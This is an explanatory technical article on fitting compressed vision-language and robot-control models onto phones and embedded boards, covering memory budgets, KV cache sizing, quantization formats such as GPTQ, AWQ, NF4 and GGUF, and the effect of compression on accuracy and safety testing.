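# Compressed Vision-Language Models on Phones, Vehicles and Robots: Memory Budgets and Safety Assurance

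## What is a compressed vision-language model, and why run one on the device?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Someone can photograph a sick plant and ask what is wrong with it, or photograph a letter and ask when the payment is due. The most capable VLMs run in data centers. A compressed VLM is one that engineers have shrunk to fit on an edge device, usually by storing the model's numbers less precisely and sometimes by removing parts of it. An edge device is hardware that runs the model where the data is collected, such as a phone, a car, a robot or a home camera.

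In *A survey on edge multimodal large models*, Chen, Shu and colleagues (2026) rule out running these models on ordinary sensors and microcontrollers. They write that phones and embedded boards can run simplified models, and that in-vehicle computers have graphics chips or other accelerators but still face limits on memory, power and response time.

Developers measure a model's size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Quantization shrinks a model by storing these numbers in fewer bits. Two billion parameters take about 4 GB at 16 bits each, a common format for uncompressed models, and about 1 GB at 4 bits. Google DeepMind counts 2.3 billion "effective" parameters in Gemma 4 E2B, a current phone-sized model, or 5.1 billion with the large tables that the model uses only for quick lookups.

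### One query, step by step

Most VLMs have three parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. In the notation of *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the vision encoder E turns the image I into a list of N vectors called visual tokens, X = E(I). The projector P, a small network, maps these tokens into the input space of the language model, Z = P(X). The language model also receives the text of the question as a list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word, and processes Z and the text vectors as one long sequence.

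The number of visual tokens per image depends on the model's design. A common type of encoder cuts the image into square patches and produces one token for each. *Phase Matters* (Murthy, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image 336 pixels on a side with patches of 14 pixels, which yields 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 visual tokens. Many models let the developer choose the number. Gemma 4 accepts budgets of 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 tokens per image, and Google DeepMind recommends the low settings for captions and video and the high ones for documents and small print. More tokens slow the response. On the phone chip that Murthy and colleagues tested, going from 24 to 224 visual tokens raised the wait for the first output from 0.36 to 0.85 seconds. The default setting also matters, since few users will ever change it. In *Raise per-image vision soft-token budget from 280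 to 1120*, lucianommartins, a contributor to the Gemma 4 E4B page, proposed quadrupling the default so that the model receives images at higher resolution.

Not all vision-language models use the three-part layout. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no vision encoder and feeds raw image patches into the language model through a linear layer.

The language model works in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole input, both image and question, at once. During decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it. To avoid recomputing intermediate results for every earlier token at each step, the software stores them in the key-value (KV) cache, which grows as the conversation gets longer.

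The phases strain different parts of the hardware. During prefill the chip fetches the model's weights from memory and applies them to hundreds of tokens together, so arithmetic is the limit. During decoding it fetches weights and a growing cache to produce a single token, then does it again for the next one, and the speed of the memory becomes the limit. Chen and colleagues write the total time for an answer of N tokens as

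time to first token + (N − 1) × time per further token.

In *PlantVLM-Edge*, Wagle, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant they built to diagnose crop diseases and pests on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded computer with a built-in graphics processor. The smallest version needs 2.01 GiB for its weights. It returns its first token after about 0.12 seconds and completes a 64-token answer in 0.78 seconds, or roughly 10 milliseconds for each token after the first.

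A phone is slower. Murthy and colleagues ran FastVLM-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on a Snapdragon 8 Elite, a chip for high-end phones. A query with one small image, a 64-token question and a 128-token answer took about 2.1 seconds on the chip's neural processing unit (NPU), which is designed for this kind of arithmetic. At the measured 113 tokens per second, generating the answer accounts for more than half of that time. The 2.1-second figure applies only when the model is already loaded and ready. After a fresh start, when the phone had to reload and recompile everything, the same query took 26.8 seconds.

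Answer length also affects response time, so a model that generates each token quickly can still keep its user waiting. In phone tests reported in *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), one small model answered an open-ended instruction in about 36 tokens, while another, SmolVLM2, used about 254.

### VRAM and unified memory

Desktops and servers usually run such models on a separate graphics card, which has its own memory, called VRAM, apart from the main processor's. Most edge devices have no VRAM. According to *CUDA for Tegra*, NVIDIA's documentation for its embedded chips, an integrated graphics processor shares a single pool of memory with the main processor and the other engines on the chip. This shared pool is called unified memory.

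A model can use nearly all of the memory on a 16 GB graphics card, but on a 16 GB phone it shares memory with the operating system, the camera software and every open app, and the amount left over changes from minute to minute. *Mobile AI is different* (Separate Concerns, 2026), written by an engineer who builds on-device models, says that an app on an 8 GB phone cannot rely on more than about 2 GB, and that the system may kill an app that takes too much. This is one engineer's rule of thumb and will vary by phone, but it explains why a model of 4 or 5 GB can be impractical on a device that nominally has room for it.

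### From answers to actions

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM extended to control a robot or vehicle. It takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and outputs actions that drive the motors.

*How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) describes two main VLA designs. In the older one, a single network generates actions the way a VLM generates words. OpenVLA, for example, produces action tokens one after another, which software then decodes into movements. Many newer systems attach a second, usually smaller network, called the action expert, to a VLM. The action expert uses the VLM's KV cache to refine a rough set of movements into a usable plan over several passes.

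Most current VLAs predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements, all at once. *VLALagBench* (2026) gives an example in which the robot carries out the first five actions of a ten-action chunk, then drops the other five when a new chunk arrives and switches to that one. Executing more of each chunk makes motion smoother and lets the model run less often, but the robot reacts more slowly when the scene changes. A person can read a VLM's answer and ignore it, but often nobody checks a VLA's output before the robot moves.

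### Why run the model locally

For robots and vehicles, the strongest reason to run the model on the device is response time. A robot may keep executing its previous commands while a model computes the next ones. Objects can move in the meantime, so the new commands are based on an outdated view of the scene. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) concludes that practical use increasingly calls for computing close to the robot. *Vision-Language Models for Edge Networks* (Sharshar, Khan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same case for traffic, where software has to recognize signs and pedestrians in time to act on them. A car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 meters during a network delay of a tenth of a second.

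Running a model on the device does not always make it faster, though. It avoids the trip over the network but uses a weaker processor. Wagle and colleagues cite 2023 measurements in which LLaVA-1.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter VLM with its language model quantized to 4 bits, took about 20 seconds to answer one question on the Jetson board and about 330 seconds on a phone. A smaller model does not always respond sooner, either. On the two edge computers tested in *VLA-HWBench*, parameter count explained at most 15% of the variation in VLA response times, which depended mainly on how many passes the model made to generate its actions.

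Lost connections are a second reason to run the model on the device. Rural internet is often unreliable, so Wagle and colleagues designed their crop assistant to work without it. The grower opens a web page over a local network, and the board does the processing. *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Shinde, Ravi and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to autonomous navigation, where a vehicle must keep working when it loses its connection.

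Running the model on the device can also help protect privacy. A camera in a home or shop records people other than its owner. Sharshar and colleagues point out that a networked surveillance camera that analyzes its own video needs to send less private material over the network. Apple gives privacy as a central reason for the design of the models it introduced in June 2026. Those models run only on the user's device or on servers that, according to Apple, are built so that nobody can store or share the data.

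Cost is another reason to run models on the device, since someone has to pay for every query sent to a data center. Wagle and colleagues list recurring cloud fees among the obstacles for farmers, and a developer who gives away an app has to cover the same kind of fees for its users. Running the model locally shifts the expense to the device's buyer, who pays for the hardware and uses battery power to run the model.

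### The case for the cloud, and for mixing the two

The main drawback of running a model on the device is lower accuracy. In Google DeepMind's published results for the Gemma 4 family, the smallest model, E2B, scores 44.2% on MMMU Pro, a test of college-level questions about images, while the largest, with 31 billion parameters, scores 76.9%. On a medical test with images, they score 23.5% and 61.3%. These differences come from using a smaller model, before any quantization. For a user with a good connection and a hard question about an X-ray, the server is the better choice.

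Phones also get hot. When Murthy and colleagues ran their VLM continuously for 15 minutes on the main processor, the chip reached 82°C and slowed down. Sustained load made responses 1.3 to 2.1 times slower, an effect that short benchmarks miss. The NPU stayed cooler and did not throttle, but a model can use it only if the NPU can run the model's operations.

Even for robots, on-board computing is not always the better choice. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) reports that a robot using π0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, calls the model about once every 500 milliseconds, and each call takes at most 100 milliseconds. A processor that serves one robot is therefore idle at least four fifths of the time. A factory has many robots and a dependable local network, so they can sensibly share a server, which can be nearby. A delivery robot on a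 sidewalk has neither other robots nearby to share a server with nor a dependable local network.

Many products will split the work between the device and servers. Apple's 2026 family has two models that run on the device and three that run on servers, the largest of which handles complex reasoning and tasks that use other software. For robots, *VLA-ULAP* (2026) interleaves calls to a large VLA in the cloud with calls to a very small action predictor on the robot. Splitting the work recovers some accuracy, but the local model must still behave acceptably on its own when the connection drops, so it still needs to be tested.

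### Phones are getting less memory

At least for now, one can no longer assume that next year's phone will have more memory and that compression will matter less. The Separate Concerns post, from November 2026, says that memory in phones is going down and gives the Pixel 11 Pro as an example. Google's specifications confirm this for the entry version, which has 12 GB of memory and 256 GB of storage, whereas every version of the Pixel 10 Pro has 16 GB of memory. The Pixel 11 Pro has 16 GB only in the versions with 512 GB or 1 TB of storage.

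A Google spokesperson blamed a "severe, supplier-driven RAM shortage" and said the company was optimizing how on-device models load and run, according to Engadget's *Google's Pixel 11 Pro and Pro XL have less RAM*. PhoneArena reports that Google vice president Shakil Barkat cited Morgan Stanley figures of $12 for a gigabyte of memory in 2026, up from $2.80 in 2025. At that price, the four missing gigabytes cost $48. Engadget notes that a major cause is AI companies buying memory for data centers, so the growth of cloud AI is making it harder to run AI on phones.

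The shortage may last. Gangwar (2026) reports in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* that the research firm IDC expects phone shipments to fall 14% in 2026 and another 12.6% in 2027, with the average price rising 16.5% to $682 that year. Google's marketing, *Pixel Performance*, recommends the 16 GB version for running on-device AI "more effortlessly". Developers who want to reach people whose phones have less memory have to compress their models further or find other methods. Apple, for example, keeps all of a 20-billion-parameter model in flash storage and loads only the parts each request needs.

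### Why this is a safety matter

The model people use on a device is often one that nobody has evaluated. A developer publishes a model with test results, and someone else ships a build of it, which is a copy compressed for a particular piece of software. Shekar, Krishnan and Jain (2026), in *Nexus*, compared a language model's results on a phone with results from a server. The two agreed on pass or fail for 171 of 180 test items and differed on the other nine, or one in twenty.

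Average scores can hide such changes. In *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026), which tests language models for use on drones, trials on a desktop computer did not predict which individual questions a model would get right on the embedded board. A developer also cannot safely assume that a compressed model that still writes well will refuse what the original refused. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) compares quality scores with direct safety tests across quantized language models, in 36 pairings. In every pairing, the two measures moved together for some models and in opposite directions for others.

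The second difficulty is that a local model often runs without monitoring from a server. A company that hosts a model can filter requests, keep logs, notice patterns of failure and replace the model for everyone overnight. Nobody does this for a crop assistant working offline in a field, and a grower who acts on a wrong diagnosis may never find out that it was wrong. Google DeepMind tested Gemma 4 without safety filters and encourages developers to add safeguards suited to their own products, so the decision is left to each app maker. Filters can also run on the device, but a second model that checks the first takes up some of the same memory.

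## How much memory does such a model need?

A model runs on a device only if everything it needs at one moment fits in memory alongside everything else the device is doing. The budget is a sum:

total memory ≥ weights + KV cache + compute buffers + runtime + operating system and other programs

The weights are the model's parameters as the device stores them. Compute buffers are scratch space for intermediate results. The runtime is the software that executes the model, such as llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models on ordinary hardware, or PyTorch, a framework that researchers use to develop them. Resident memory is the memory actually occupied while the model runs. The model's file size includes little more than the weights.

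One well-measured example is a robot that finds its way around buildings. In *StreamVLN*, Wei, Wan and colleagues (2025) built a model that reads camera images and a written instruction and outputs moves: forward, turn left, turn right or stop. They ran it on a workstation with an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card, and sent the commands to a robot dog over a network. In *EdgeVLN*, Jonna, Namgung and colleagues (2026) compressed the model to run on a Jetson Orin NX, an NVIDIA embedded computer with 16 GB of unified memory.

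### The weights

Engineers often keep different parts of a model at different precision, so the formula adds up the parts:

weights in bytes = sum over parts of (parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8)

StreamVLN's 8.03 billion parameters take 16.06 GB at 16 bits each, which leaves no room for anything else on the board. Jonna and colleagues quantized only the language model's feed-forward blocks, the layers that transform each token on its own. These hold 5.70 billion parameters. The vision encoder, the projector, the attention layers and the tables that convert between words and vectors hold the other 2.33 billion. Those parameters stayed at 16 bits, so they take 4.66 GB however much the feed-forward blocks are compressed.

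With the feed-forward blocks at 8 bits, the total is 5.70 + 4.66 = 10.36 GB, exactly the size that Jonna and colleagues report. With those blocks at 4 bits, the total should be 7.51 GB, but the build they chose takes 7.94 GB. Much of the difference comes from scaling factors, extra numbers that the runtime uses to convert the compressed values back into approximations of the originals. The file size implies that the feed-forward blocks take about 4.6 bits per weight.

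This "4-bit" model averages 7.9 bits per weight across all 8.03 billion parameters, so it is about twice the 4 GB expected at half a byte per parameter. The unquantized parts also explain why reducing the bit width further helps less and less. The 2-bit build takes 6.44 GB, only 19% less than the 4-bit one.

### The KV cache

For every token in its context, each layer of the language model stores two vectors, a key and a value. The cache therefore takes

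2 × layers × KV heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

Attention heads are parallel units within a layer that each compare tokens in their own way. In many recent models, several heads share one set of keys and values. The number of KV heads is the number of these sets.

The navigation system StreamVLN uses Qwen2-7B as its language model. Alibaba's configuration file for the chat version lists 28 layers, 28 attention heads, 4 KV heads and vectors of 3,584 numbers, so each head handles 3,584 ÷ 28 = 128 numbers. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, the keys and values for one token take 2 × 28 × 4 × 128 × 2 = 57,344 bytes. StreamVLN keeps up to 32 camera frames of 196 visual tokens each, and the cache for all 6,272 tokens takes 0.36 GB. The instruction and past moves add a little more.

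The size of the cache depends heavily on the number of KV heads. If all 28 attention heads had their own keys and values, the same frames would need 2.5 GB. A developer who takes the number of attention heads from the configuration file instead of the number of KV heads will overestimate the cache by a factor of seven.

Published figures need checking against the formula too. Wei and colleagues write that 2,000 tokens can take around 5 GB, but the formula gives 0.11 GB for this model, and only 1.6 GB even with 28 KV heads and 32-bit numbers. Their figure may include other working memory.

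A robot that kept every frame would eventually run out of memory. At Qwen2-7B's maximum of 32,768 tokens, the cache would reach 1.9 GB. Wei and colleagues limit the cache with a sliding window, which holds recent frames in full and a sample of older ones. On the Jetson, Jonna and colleagues clear the context every 32 steps and feed back sampled earlier frames. They also drop visual tokens for any spot in the room that a newer frame covers, which removed 41.7% of the tokens fed back. If they feed back eight frames, the number in StreamVLN's memory, this saves less than 40 MB. The main benefit is speed, as the average step fell from 0.744 to 0.672 seconds.

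### From file size to resident memory

The chosen build's weights and cache take up 8.30 GB, but its measured peak was 11.35 GB. The other 3 GB or so went to compute buffers, the runtime and probably the operating system, since Jonna and colleagues checked each run's starting memory against that of the idle board. At the peak, 4.8 GB of the board's 16.14 GB pool was still free.

The size of the compute buffers is hard to predict because it depends on how the runtime schedules the work. If the runtime processed all 6,272 visual tokens at once, the widest intermediate result in a single feed-forward block would take 6,272 × 18,944 × 2 bytes, or 0.24 GB. Processing the tokens in batches of 512 would reduce this to 0.02 GB.

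Jonna and colleagues measured six builds of the same model. INT8, INT4, NF4, IQ4_NL and INT2 are quantization formats, and the digit in each name gives the nominal number of bits.

| Build | File size | Peak resident memory | Time per step | Energy per step | Navigation success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16.06 GB | 14.99 GB | 13.98 s | 151.68 J | 57.69% |
| INT8 | 10.36 GB | 15.98 GB | out of memory after 8 steps | none | 57.04% |
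| INT4 | 7.68 GB | 15.85 GB | 21.21 s | 419.70 J | 57.48% |
| NF4 | 7.68 GB | 14.70 GB | 1.06 s | 19.31 J | 57.15% |
| IQ4_NL | 7.94 GB | 11.35 GB | 0.67 s | 11.41 J | 57.31% |
| INT2 | 6.44 GB | 16.03 GB | 21.81 s | 437.86 J | 46.00% |

File size is a poor predictor of the values in the other columns. The smallest file had the highest peak memory use. The INT4 build has a slightly smaller file than the IQ4_NL build, but it occupied 4.5 GB more memory and used 36.8 times the energy.

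The runtime accounts for much of this. INT4 and NF4 ran under PyTorch, which takes roughly 3 GB of the board's memory by itself, and IQ4_NL ran under llama.cpp. PyTorch cannot multiply 4-bit numbers directly on this board, so it must expand the weights first. Jonna and colleagues attribute INT4's 21-second steps to this conversion. NF4 needed about one second under the same framework, so PyTorch alone does not explain the delay.

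According to the paper's abstract, only the IQ4_NL build fits the board, but the NF4 build also completed the test, with 1.4 GB of memory to spare. That margin is small for a robot that has to run other software.

The INT8 build loaded and worked for eight navigation steps before the system killed it. A tester who only started the model and asked it one question would have missed the failure.

The 16-bit build could run only because the board kept 20 of the model's 28 layers, plus the output layer, in memory and read the rest from storage for every token. It drew the least power of any build, 10.85 watts, because the graphics processor was idle most of the time. But energy per step is a more useful measure than power draw for a battery-powered robot, and each step took so long that this build used 13.3 times as much energy per step as IQ4_NL.

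### Did the compressed model still find its way?

The success rates come from a closed-loop test, in which each action changes what the model sees next, so one wrong turn can put the robot in a different room and ruin the rest of the episode. Jonna and colleagues ran each build through 1,839 episodes in a simulator made from scans of real buildings. They counted an episode as a success when the robot stopped on its own close enough to the goal.

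The success rate fell from 57.69% at 16 bits to 57.31% with IQ4_NL, a difference of seven episodes, which is too few to distinguish from chance. At 2 bits, the robot failed in 215 more episodes than at 16 bits.

Jonna and colleagues scored all builds on the same graphics processor, because identical models behave increasingly differently on different chips once each action affects the next image. They measured memory, time and energy on the Jetson while the robot stood still, using 89 frames that the robot's camera had recorded on an earlier drive. This made the comparison fair, because a build that got lost on a live drive would have used more energy just by taking a longer route. But these tests do not show how well a build navigates when it runs on the Jetson and the robot is moving, and the energy figures exclude the motors.

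The average of 0.67 seconds per step also includes long pauses. The model generated moves for only 24 of the 89 frames, taking 2.49 seconds each time to produce four moves. The other requests returned a stored move within 0.024 seconds. Wei and colleagues' remote workstation needed 0.27 seconds for four moves, plus a network delay of 0.2 seconds indoors or 1.0 second outdoors. The workstation was therefore faster in both settings, so the reasons to run the model on board are that images stay on the robot and the robot can work without a connection.

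Even without compression, the robot often reached its goal but failed to stop there. At 16 bits, it came close enough to the goal in 65.04% of episodes, 7.35 percentage points more than it succeeded in. With IQ4_NL, the gap was 6.80 points. Jonna and colleagues used a little of the freed memory for LATTE, an 8.2 MB network that uses the model's internal activations to estimate how close the robot is to its goal. It stops the robot once the estimated closeness has peaked and started to fall.

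LATTE turned 26 failed episodes into successes and 13 successful ones into failures, which raised the success rate to 58.02% and added 0.013 seconds per step. Jonna and colleagues chose its trigger settings using the same episodes on which they report results, so they describe the gain as an upper bound. Simpler add-ons that used image features, with or without the instruction, made navigation worse, and the worst of them cut the success rate to 45.46%.

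### Why memory bandwidth limits speed

Having enough memory does not guarantee that a model will be fast. Since decoding fetches the weights and the cache again for every token, memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver per second, sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ bandwidth ÷ (weights read per token + cache read per token)

NVIDIA's *Jetson Orin NX Module Series Datasheet* (2022) gives a memory bandwidth of 102.4 GB/s. Generation reads about 6 GB of the 7.94 GB IQ4_NL build per token. The rest is mostly the vision encoder, which runs once per image, and the input word table, from which the model fetches a single row. A full cache adds 0.36 GB, bringing the total to about 6.4 GB per token and limiting speed to 16 tokens per second at best (102.4 ÷ 6.4). At 16 bits, each token would require reading 14.5 GB, which would limit speed to 7 tokens per second even if the board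 had room for the model. Quantization therefore slightly more than doubles the maximum speed, and would increase it further if it covered the whole language model.

A faster processor does not raise this ceiling. *Characterizing VLA Models* (2026) compares two generations of NVIDIA's embedded computers, Orin and Thor, on a VLA that reasons in words before it acts. Generation took about 75% of the time for each step. Thor has five times Orin's computing power but completed a step only 1.4 times as fast. NVIDIA lists memory bandwidth of 204.8 GB/s for the AGX Orin, the larger Orin board, and 273 GB/s for Thor, which is 1.33 times as much. If the comparison used the AGX Orin, bandwidth accounts for most of the improvement.

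On Thor, slow memory limits the speed of even image encoding and prefill. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* attributes this to the type of memory used in embedded boards, which uses less power but is slower. It lists memory bandwidths of about 1 TB/s for an RTX 4090 and 8 TB/s for the B100, a data-center chip. With the IQ4_NL build and a full cache, the formula gives a maximum of about 43 tokens per second on Thor and 157 on the RTX 4090.

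Real systems can fall well short of these ceilings because bandwidth is not their only limit. *VLA-HWBench* found no single bottleneck across several optimized VLAs. Bandwidth limited the stages that handle few tokens, such as generating actions on the Jetson. Inefficient low-level code slowed image encoding and prefill, and the main processor slowed input preparation. The formula can therefore rule out some devices as too slow, but a device that passes may still be too slow in practice.

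Phones are gaining memory bandwidth but not capacity. Apple (2026) reports that the iPhone 18 Pro's chip has 50% more memory bandwidth than its predecessor. Both the new phone and the iPhone 17 Pro have 12 GB of memory, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max* (2026). Apple does not advertise this figure, which MacRumors found in Apple's developer software. With the same model, the new phone could generate text up to 1.5 times as fast, but it cannot hold a larger model than the iPhone 17 Pro can.

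### How much of a device's memory can one app use?

Some of a phone's memory never reaches the operating system at all, because the graphics chip, the modem, the camera processor and other hardware reserve it. On Android phones this takes between 500 MiB and more than 2 GiB, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Memory Limiter*. (A GiB is about 7% more than a GB.)

Android 17 also introduced standard memory limits for each app. An app visible on the screen may use 5 GiB on an 8 GB phone, 8 GiB on a 12 GB phone and 10 GiB on a 16 GB phone. For an app working in the background, the limits are 3, 4 and 5 GiB. An assistant that watches for events while its user does something else can therefore use about half as much memory as one open on the screen. When an app exceeds its limit, the system slows it down by compressing its idle memory and dropping data that it can reload from storage.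 If the app keeps requesting more memory, the system kills it. Apps cannot look up their own limit while running.

The limits began on Google's Pixel phones, and Google expects more manufacturers to adopt them over the coming year, according to Android Developers, its site for app makers. The Galaxy S26 Ultra launched with Android 16 (Samsung, 2026), so the limits can apply to it only after an update.

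Google's app store will apply a stricter standard from February 2027. MobileSyrup's *Google enforcing new Android app memory limits in February* lists the thresholds for apps in use as 2.25 GB on an 8 GB phone, 3.25 GB on a 12 GB phone and 4.25 GB on a 16 GB phone. The first is close to the 2 GB rule of thumb from Separate Concerns. The store thresholds work differently from Android's system limits, though news coverage tends to merge the two. An app can stay under Android's limit and still break the store's rule, and The Next Web's *Google will limit how much memory Android apps can use* (2026) quotes Google's warning that such apps may lose visibility in the store.

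Whether a model breaks these rules depends partly on how the runtime loads it. The 5.1 billion parameters of Gemma 4 E2B would take 2.9 GB at 4.5 bits each, which exceeds the store's threshold for an 8 GB phone even without any cache or buffers. But Google's measure leaves out memory private to the graphics chip and memory backed by a file, according to Android Developers' *About memory management*. If a runtime maps the weights file into memory and reads pages from it as needed, those pages do not count. However, they are among the first that Android drops when an app exceeds its limit, and the phone then has to read them from storage again, much as the Jetson did with the 16-bit build.

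Apple doesn't publish the memory limit for iPhone apps. It lets developers request a higher limit on some iPhones but tells them to make sure the app still works without it. In a post on Apple's developer forum, *iPhone app memory limit seems capped to 6GB*, a developer who had requested the higher limit measured a ceiling of about 6 GB on both an iPhone 17 Pro Max with 12 GB of memory and an older iPhone with 8 GB. A multimodal version of Gemma 4 took 4.4 GB, leaving about 1.7 GB for processing the input. A full test with image, video and audio completed only after the developer cut one graphics buffer from 512 to 64 MB.

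Another forum post, *Metal recommendedMaxWorkingSetSize vs actual RAM on iPhone (LLM load fails)*, describes a 7.32 GB model that would not load on a 12 GB iPhone Air, although the graphics system's recommended maximum was 8 GiB. An actual limit of around 6 GB would explain the failure. These are individual developers' reports, and an iOS update could change the numbers.

| Device | Total memory | Memory bandwidth | What one app may use |
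|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 17 Pro | 12 GB | no figure from Apple | no figure from Apple; about 6 GB in a developer's test of the Pro Max |
| iPhone 18 Pro | 12 GB | 50% above iPhone 17 Pro | no figure from Apple |
| Galaxy S26 Ultra | 12 GB, or 16 GB with 1 TB of storage | not in Samsung's specifications | 8 or 10 GiB if it adopts Android 17's standard limits |
| Jetson Orin NX 16GB | 16 GB | 102.4 GB/s | whatever the other software leaves |
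| Jetson AGX Orin 64GB | 64 GB | 204.8 GB/s | whatever the other software leaves |
| Jetson Thor (T5000) | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | whatever the other software leaves |

The same calculation applies to cars and home cameras. A car's computer may have to hold other driving software that the system must not shut down, so the model can use only the memory that remains. In a camera with 2 GB of memory, for example, a model with two billion parameters at 4.5 bits per parameter would take 1.1 GB, and its cache and buffers would have to share the rest with the video software.

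A model classed as small in a benchmark may still need more memory than a phone allows one app. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference*, which tests language models on the iPhone 17 Pro and the Galaxy S26 Ultra, counts a model as small if it fits in 8 GB with room for about 8,000 tokens of cache. Eight gigabytes is more than the developer measured for a single app on the iPhone, and nearly two and a half times what Google will soon consider acceptable for apps in its store on a 12 GB phone.

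## How are models made small enough to fit?

Weights take up most of the memory, so compression usually starts with them. An engineer can store each weight in fewer bits, delete some weights, or train a smaller model. Other methods reduce the number of visual tokens, shrink the KV cache, or leave most of the model in storage until a query needs it. Products often combine several of these methods.

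### Rounding weights to fewer bits

Quantization takes a trained model and replaces each weight with a small integer. With b bits there are 2^b integers available, so 4 bits allow 16 different values. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SPEED-Q*, give the usual formula for a group of weights:

q = clamp(round(w ÷ s + z), 0, 2^b − 1)

The scale s is the distance between neighboring levels, and the zero point z is the integer that stands for zero. "Clamp" moves any result outside the range to the nearest end of it. The scale and zero point come from the largest and smallest weights in the group:

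s = (max − min) ÷ (2^b − 1), z = round(−min ÷ s)

To use the model, the runtime converts each integer back into an approximate weight, s × (q − z).

Four example weights, −0.42, 0.10, 0.33 and 0.78, span a range of 1.20. At 4 bits, the scale is 1.20 ÷ 15 = 0.08 and the zero point is round(0.42 ÷ 0.08) = 5. At 2 bits, the scale is 1.20 ÷ 3 = 0.40 and the zero point is 1.

| Original weight | 4-bit integer | Restored value | 2-bit integer | Restored value |
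|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.42 | 0 | −0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |
| 0.10 | 6 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 0.33 | 9 | 0.32 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 0.78 | 15 | 0.80 | 3 | 0.80 |

No weight moves by more than 0.02 at 4 bits. At 2 bits, the second weight disappears altogether.

One unusually large weight can cause the same error at 4 bits. If the last weight were 7.8, the scale would grow to about 0.55 and the second weight would again become zero. Engineers limit this error by quantizing weights in small groups, each with its own scale, so that an outlier affects only the other weights in its group.

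The scales take up space too. If 32 weights share one 16-bit scale, each weight takes 4 + 16 ÷ 32 = 4.5 bits. This format needs no zero point because its levels are fixed around zero. Larger groups use fewer bits per weight but round more coarsely. A group of 128 weights with a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit zero point takes 4.25 bits per weight. Guo and colleagues also quantize the scales, a method they take from llama.cpp, which lets them use groups of only 32 weights at 4.28 bits per weight.

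The price of a smaller, faster build is that every weight is slightly wrong, and nobody can recover the original from it.

Most methods for phones quantize only the weights and do the arithmetic at higher precision. Some chips run faster if the activations, the intermediate results passed between layers, are also integers. Chen and colleagues describe 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations as a choice for products that prioritize speed and can tolerate an accuracy loss of 5 to 10%. They write that developers often stay at 16 or 8 bits for medical diagnosis and factory inspection.

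### GPTQ, AWQ, NF4 and GGUF

Plain rounding applies the formula to each weight separately. It needs no data, but it treats all errors as equally bad, even though an error in a weight affects the output in proportion to the input that the weight multiplies. GPTQ and AWQ therefore run a small set of sample inputs, called calibration data, through the model to find out which errors matter most.

GPTQ rounds a layer's weights one column at a time. After each column, it adjusts the columns it has not yet rounded to cancel as much as possible of the error in the layer's output. Suppose two inputs always rise and fall together, and rounding has raised the first one's weight by 0.02. GPTQ can then lower the second one's weight by 0.02 before rounding it. The layer's output ends up closer to the original than with plain rounding, even though individual weights may end up further from their original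 values.

AWQ identifies inputs that tend to be large. It multiplies the weights for those inputs by a factor, say 2, before rounding, and divides the inputs by the same factor. This leaves the product unchanged but halves the effect of the rounding error on the output. A large factor can widen the range of the group of weights being rounded together, making the other weights in it less precise, so AWQ searches for the factor that best balances the two effects.

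NF4 replaces the evenly spaced levels in the formula with 16 unevenly spaced ones. Trained weights cluster around zero in a roughly bell-shaped distribution, so NF4 puts more levels there and fewer at the extremes.

GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp reads, can hold weights quantized in many ways. Its simplest 4-bit type, Q4_0, uses the groups of 32 described above. Q4_K stores both a scale and a minimum for each group of 32, but compresses them to 6 bits each, so like Q4_0 it takes 4.5 bits per weight. IQ4_NL, the type that worked best on Jonna and colleagues' robot, has unevenly spaced levels. Files labeled Q4_K_M, such as the one in OpenBMB's *MiniCPM V 4.6 gguf*, store some sensitive parts at higher precision and so average more than 4.5 bits per weight.

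The label "4-bit" therefore gives little information about a build. Two 4-bit builds of the same model can differ in rounding method, quantization levels, group size, calibration data and which parts stay at 16 bits.

### Why image and text tokens need different treatment

Calibration is harder for a VLM than for a text model. An image can contribute hundreds of tokens and the question only a few dozen, so a method that minimizes the average error over all tokens will mostly reduce error on the image tokens, even though errors on text tokens do more harm.

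Lee and Lee (2027), in *MoMoVL*, compared how sensitive a VLM is to disturbances in text and image tokens, using 128 captioned photographs and MolmoE-1B, which has 7.2 billion parameters. For each token, they calculated the gradient, which shows how strongly a small disturbance to that token changes the model's loss, its measure of error. On average across layers, the text tokens' gradients added up to 5.56 times those of the image tokens, although there were far fewer text tokens. Lee and Lee think this is because neighboring patches of an image largely repeat each other, while each word carries more information. For example, the other patches can compensate for a small error in one of forty patches of sky, but the other words in a question can't compensate for a damaged "not".

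Modality-balanced quantization (MBQ), a method from 2025, puts these gradients into the calibration. It chooses its quantization settings to minimize

g_text × (output error on text tokens) + g_image × (output error on image tokens)

where each g is the average gradient for that kind of token. Consider a setting that reduces the image error by 2 units but increases the text error by 1. Without the gradients, it looks like an improvement. If text counts five times as much, it is clearly worse, and MBQ rejects it. The resulting build is no smaller than one made with AWQ. MBQ changes only which errors the build contains.

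The parts of a VLM may also differ in how sensitive they are to rounding. Guo and colleagues compared gradients during training in InternVL2.5-1B, a small VLM, and found much larger ones in the language model than in the vision encoder. They conclude that the language model is more fragile. Gradient size is indirect evidence, however. Rounding each part separately and measuring how much performance drops would be a more direct test.

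Many tools quantize only the language model and leave the vision encoder at 16 bits. This increases file size only slightly for a large model but substantially for a small one. In InternVL3-1B, the vision encoder holds 304 million of the 938 million parameters. The file is 942 MB with only the language model at 4 bits, and 485 MB with both parts at 4 bits.
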